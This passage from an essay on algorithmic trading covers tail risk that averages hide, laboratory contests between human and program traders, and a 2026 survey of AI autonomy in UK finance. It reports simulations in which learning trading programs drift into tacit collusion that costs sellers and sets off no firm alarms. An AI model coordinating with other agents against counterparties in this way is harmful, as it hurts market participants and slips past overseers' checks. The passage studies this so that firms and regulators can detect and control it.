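The table also cannot include a crash worse than any so far. If a failure costing $500 billion happened on average once in 250 years, it would cancel a saving of $2 billion a year. The chance of seeing none in 39 years would still be about 86 percent, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the danger doesn't exist. Citigroup's $444 billion basket, part of which its controls stopped by luck, is a reason to take such a failure seriously. Angel argues that however good firms' quality control becomes, another catastrophic fault will eventually get through, so firms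 need plans to contain the damage. He thinks people would have caught such faults earlier when they handled every order. They would probably have caught a runaway router, but the broker who oversold by 651 contracts in October 1987 was handling the order himself.

### Why an average says little about the worst day

Suppose programs save investors 0.17 basis points on each of 1,000 trading days, about four years, for a total of 170 basis points. A single day of prices 1.7 percent worse than human traders would have given would cancel those savings, and a smaller gap would be enough if trading was heavier that day. A study covering eight months is unlikely to include such a day. The main sample for the Hybrid Market ran from June 2006 to May 2007, ending before the financial crisis.

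Researchers also remove extreme values, because these are usually errors and a single one could outweigh thousands of normal trades. Hendershott and colleagues trimmed the most extreme 0.1 percent of their figures. Hendershott and Moulton dropped any trade at less than half the previous price and any quote with a spread above 25 percent. But some of the extreme values on 6 May 2010 were real, and the same filters would have deleted a sale at one cent and many of the quotes around it.

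Programs may also behave differently under stress, which data from calm markets can't show. When the Swiss central bank suddenly removed its cap on the franc in January 2015, the currency jumped. According to a Bank of England study quoted in *HFT Bibliography2019* (2019), a collection of research summaries, algorithmic traders withdrew and added volatility that carried no information, "while human traders did the opposite". In 1987, though, many human dealers withdrew too. One remedy is to require firms to keep quoting. The same collection cites work by Bessembinder and colleagues in which stricter duties on the exchange's designated market makers were associated with narrower spreads, which suggests that such a requirement need not make ordinary trading more expensive.

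As a safeguard for bad days, the New York Stock Exchange's Hybrid Market stopped automatic trading when prices reached certain limits. Hendershott and Moulton note that automatic trading was available 98.9 percent of the time just after the system's introduction. In February 2007, within weeks of switching the last stocks to the system, the exchange loosened the limits. They had seldom interrupted trading, but a few weeks was far too little time to learn how loose they could safely be.

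## Laboratory markets, simulations and surveys: people and learning programs as traders

Programs already did much of the trading in the New York and Stockholm markets, so studies of those markets cannot show whether people could have kept making these decisions. Laboratory markets provide better evidence because a researcher can put people and programs in the same market and control how fast the programs act.

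The researcher gives each buyer a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. If a buyer may pay up to $2.00, a seller must get at least $1.50, and they trade at $1.80, the buyer earns 20 cents and the seller 30. Because the researcher knows everyone's limits, she can work out the equilibrium price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. A trader's efficiency is their actual profit as a percentage of what they would have made if every trade had taken place at that price. Researchers can't calculate this for a real market because they don't know the traders' limits.

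### The IBM experiments

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) was the first study to let people and programs trade with each other in such a market. The IBM team ran six experiments, each with equal numbers of people and programs. In two of them, the programs followed a simple rule. A seller with a minimum of $2.00 might add a 10 percent margin, ask $2.20, and then adjust the margin in response to other offers and trades. In the other four, the programs used recent trading to estimate the chance that someone would accept each possible price, and chose the price with the highest expected profit.

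The programs could have traded much faster than people can type, so the researchers made them pause between actions. In five of the experiments the pause lasted about one second, and in the sixth it lasted about five seconds.

The programs earned more than the people in all six. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011), a review for the British government, reports that the programs averaged 10,381 units of profit and the people 7,358, so the programs earned 41 percent more. Efficiency was 102.6 percent for the programs and 87.6 percent for the people. The programs could score above 100 because they took profit that people would have earned at the equilibrium price.

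The IBM study ran only six sessions, and only one used the slower programs. Its result came in 2001, when the Pacific exchange had been executing orders automatically for 32 years and Island had been open for five. Szostek checked more than 150 papers that cited the study and found only two that reported new experiments with people and programs, both by the same pair of researchers. Firms may have run private tests, but the public experimental evidence played no part in the early decisions to automate and very little in the later ones.

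### Slower and faster programs

The IBM result turned out to depend on the design of the market. In the traditional design, traders receive their whole allotment of orders at the start of a short trading "day". *Too Fast Too Furious* (Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, 2012) reports that when orders were fed into the market steadily for 20 minutes, people beat programs that acted once a second. A later study, *Why Robots Failed*, traced some of the programs' defeats to how they managed their orders. People sometimes beat programs that handled one order at a time, but never beat programs that handled several at once.

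Cartlidge and colleagues used the steady design to test the effect of the programs' speed. They ran seven experiments, each with six graduate students and six programs. The programs acted every ten seconds in four experiments and every tenth of a second in the other three.

| | Programs act every 10 seconds | Programs act every 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of programs | 95.7% | 96.6% |
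| Efficiency of people | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| Efficiency of the whole market | 96.0% | 93.6% |

The faster programs did not do significantly better than the slower ones, but the students did worse against the faster ones. Cartlidge and colleagues guess that the fast programs' quotes either confused the students or vanished before they could use them. The students had no trading experience, and a professional might have learned to ignore the rapidly changing quotes.

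A larger experiment at Wuhan University suggests that speed can also hurt the fast trader. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (*Speed Traps*, 2020) recruited 746 students and matched some of them against IBM's simple programs, which acted about once a second or once every five seconds. With people and programs on both sides of the market, the faster programs captured 50 percent of the possible gains and people captured 49 percent, a far smaller gap than IBM found.

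The faster programs did badly when they traded only with people. Six of them selling to six human buyers kept 14 percent of the gains, although about half would have gone to the sellers at the equilibrium price. The slower programs kept 43 percent. As the only seller in the market, a fast program kept 33 percent, a person 76 percent and a slow program 86 percent. A fast program that lowers its price whenever nobody buys makes about five cuts in the time the slower version makes one, and the buyers learn to wait. This weakness comes from one simple rule, and a firm could correct it by making the program lower its price more slowly.

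Speed also changed who traded with whom. If it had made no difference, half of all trades would have been between a person and a program. The share was 48 percent with the slower programs and 36 percent with the faster ones. The review *Modelling financial markets using human-agent experiments* reports the same shift in real markets toward programs trading with one another. Johnson's group had suspected that this shift caused the tiny crashes in single stocks.

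### How long a person takes

Peng and colleagues also timed their students. For two minutes each student repeatedly picked the highest of three numbers and was paid for each correct answer. The average was 31, or one every 3.9 seconds, and the best student managed one every 2.2 seconds. The fastest firms in the London message records responded in 29 microseconds, so they could have responded more than 75,000 times while the best student picked one number.

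The test includes reading and answering, so it overstates the time a trained dealer needs to cancel a quote when he already knows what to watch for. Cartlidge and colleagues assume, without having measured it, that no one could reliably react in a tenth of a second. A tenth of a second is still more than 3,000 times as long as 29 microseconds.

People could have kept choosing prices if the rules had made everyone trade at a human pace. At 3.9 seconds per simple choice, the 15 seconds that a specialist had on the Midwest exchange's MAX system were enough for about four choices, and Taiwan's old 25-second auctions for about six. But by the end of 2005, an average large stock in New York generated about 250 messages a minute, and it would have taken about 16 people working at that speed to look at them all. Programs produced much of that traffic, so they created part of the need for automation.

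De Luca and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt ran six sessions with people alone and 12 that mixed people with programs following a simple arbitrage strategy. The mixed markets were more efficient than the people-only markets when the researchers had told people that programs were present, and less efficient when they had not.

### What a good score proves

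In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that bid at random, barred only from trading at a loss. These "zero-intelligence" traders captured almost as much of the possible gains as people did. Aldridge concludes that the rules of a market account for most of the result. If so, a high score for the market as a whole is weak evidence that the programs in it have any judgement.

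Dave Cliff, a co-author of the British review, showed in 1997 that the result held only for some patterns of supply and demand, and that under others just as ordinary, the random traders settled on the wrong prices. The same program could therefore pass a test in one market and fail in another.

A program may also do well only because other traders use different strategies. In a contest at the Santa Fe Institute, a program called Kaplan's Sniper beat much more elaborate rivals by waiting until the gap between the best bid and the best offer was small, then taking the deal. When every trader in a market uses it, each waits for the others, and almost no one trades until shortly before the close. Its owner could not have discovered this by testing it against the programs that others were using at the time. Portfolio insurance in 1987 also depended on other traders behaving differently.

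### Learning to trade less

The programs in these experiments followed rules that people had written and adjusted a few numbers. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that learn their strategy from scratch, and found that such programs can learn to hold back from competing, and so earn more than competition would allow, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

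The setting is a repeated version of a 1985 model by Albert Kyle, in which a few traders know what a share is worth and their buying moves its price. In a simplified case, two programs both know that a share priced at $20 is worth $21, and every 100 shares they buy in total raises the price they both pay by 10 cents.

| Program A buys | Program B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
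| 333 shares | 333 shares | $20.67 | $111 | $111 |
| 250 shares | 250 shares | $20.50 | $125 | $125 |
| 250 shares | 375 shares | $20.63 | $94 | $141 |

The first row is the competitive result, because neither program could gain by changing only its own order. Both would do better in the second row, but there either could gain by buying more, as B does in the third.

Each program learns by a method called Q-learning, which works roughly like this:

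1. The program keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation, such as the last price and the current value of the share.
2. It usually places the order with the highest score, and occasionally tries another at random.
3. After trading, it moves that order's score toward the profit it has just made plus ρ times the best score available in the next situation. The number ρ, a little below one, sets how much future profit counts.
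4. It repeats this until its choices stop changing.

The programs never see each other's orders. Dou and colleagues identify two ways in which they still end up near the second row.

The first relies on the price. If B raises its order to 375 shares, the price is about $20.63 instead of the usual $20.50. The programs learn to follow such an unusual price with some rounds of heavy buying, which take both back to the first row. B gained $16 by buying more but loses $14 in each of those rounds, so two rounds are enough to outweigh the gain. B's table comes to reflect this, and B stops placing the larger order. Dou and colleagues call this a price-trigger strategy. It needs a market with little random trading by others, because random orders also move the price and would hide B's larger order. It also needs many investors who trade without reacting to information.

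The second comes from a flaw in the learning, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose other people's random buying adds 50 cents to the price. Two programs that each bought 333 shares lose $56 apiece, while two that each bought 250 break even. After an unlucky round like this, a program lowers its score for the larger order and rarely tries it again, so the score stays too low. A lucky round makes a score too high, but the program then keeps placing the order, and later results correct the score. The errors that last are therefore the low scores, and they are worst for large orders. Both programs drift toward small orders without learning anything about each other.

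The sellers bear the cost. In the example they get $20.50 a share instead of $20.67, and the price reflects less of the programs' information.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", which means a secret agreement, because the Wharton paper denies any agreement or intent. He has a point about blame, which matters legally. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, quotes the researchers as saying that the programs need no coordination of the kind that breaks antitrust law. But the objection does not change the sellers' 17 cents.

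It is harder to say how far the result applies to real markets. The simulated programs play the same game against the same opponents until their behaviour settles. Real firms change their programs often, and a new rival that bought 375 shares would profit from the restraint of the other two. A program trained on past prices also faces no retaliation, which would make the first mechanism harder to learn. However, *Human-machine social systems*, a review by Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), cites studies of petrol stations and online shops that support the simulations of pricing programs. Petrol stations have few nearby rivals, and those rivals rarely change, so they resemble the simulation more than the market for a busy share does. The trading result is best read as a warning about markets with few informed traders.

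It is also a problem for a firm that judges programs by their results. Each program in the second row sends small orders, makes steady profits and sets off no alarm. The controls Knight lacked would have stopped a runaway router, but they would not have flagged these programs.

Software agents built on large language models differ because they start with what they have learned from text instead of an empty table. These simulations cannot show whether such agents would learn the same restraint. But over-pruning arises when several programs share one learning flaw, and trading agents that different firms build on the same company's model could share other flaws.

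### What firms say they let AI decide

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the fourth survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority have made of AI in British finance. They published it on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86 percent used AI, compared with 75 percent in 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the figures on autonomy:

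- 80 percent of respondents had deployed AI agents, most of which recommend actions while people decide and carry them out.
- 2 percent had deployed agents with broad autonomy.
- Fewer than 10 percent expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned uses.

These percentages describe firms, whereas the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) counted uses of AI. It found that 55 percent of uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Because one figure of 2 percent counts firms and the other counts uses, the match does not show that nothing changed between the surveys. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the newer survey's detailed findings rest on 105 full responses unless otherwise stated, so 2 percent would be about two firms.

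The low figure for executing trades is surprising because programs have executed most American share trades for years without anyone approving each order. Firms probably do not count an execution algorithm that follows a fixed rule as an AI agent. The restraint that Jakubowski (2026) sees in the survey, in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, applies to one new kind of program doing a task that older kinds already do.

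The survey answers are most consistent with firms deciding where to use the new agents by how much is at stake. Firms use them for internal productivity, coding and messages to customers, but keep them away from payments and trades. In 2024 the firms rated 62 percent of their AI uses as having low materiality, meaning little effect on the business if they went wrong. If ease of measurement were the main test, trading should have been an early use, because a firm can compare the price of every trade with the market within seconds, whereas a bad decision about a customer may take years to show. Speed was a major reason to automate quoting, but it is little reason to use agents that take seconds to compose an answer.

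But a firm whose existing algorithms work well may have no use for an agent in trading, and it would give the same survey answer as a firm that was afraid to use one. High stakes also do not deter every firm. The ten largest respondents, which have the most to lose, accounted for 62 percent of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, compared with 43 percent of AI systems overall.

The survey records what firms told their own regulators, who hold senior managers personally responsible for AI systems, so firms have a reason to report that a person makes the decision. The survey also does not measure how much that person does. A trader approved Citigroup's basket, for example, but clicked past 711 warnings after reading at most 18 of them.

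Legal 500 reports that the Financial Conduct Authority will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. These reports may be a better source because, if firms comply, regulators will learn for the first time how often a control stopped a faulty system before it did harm. That figure was missing for the routers that did not fail like Knight's.
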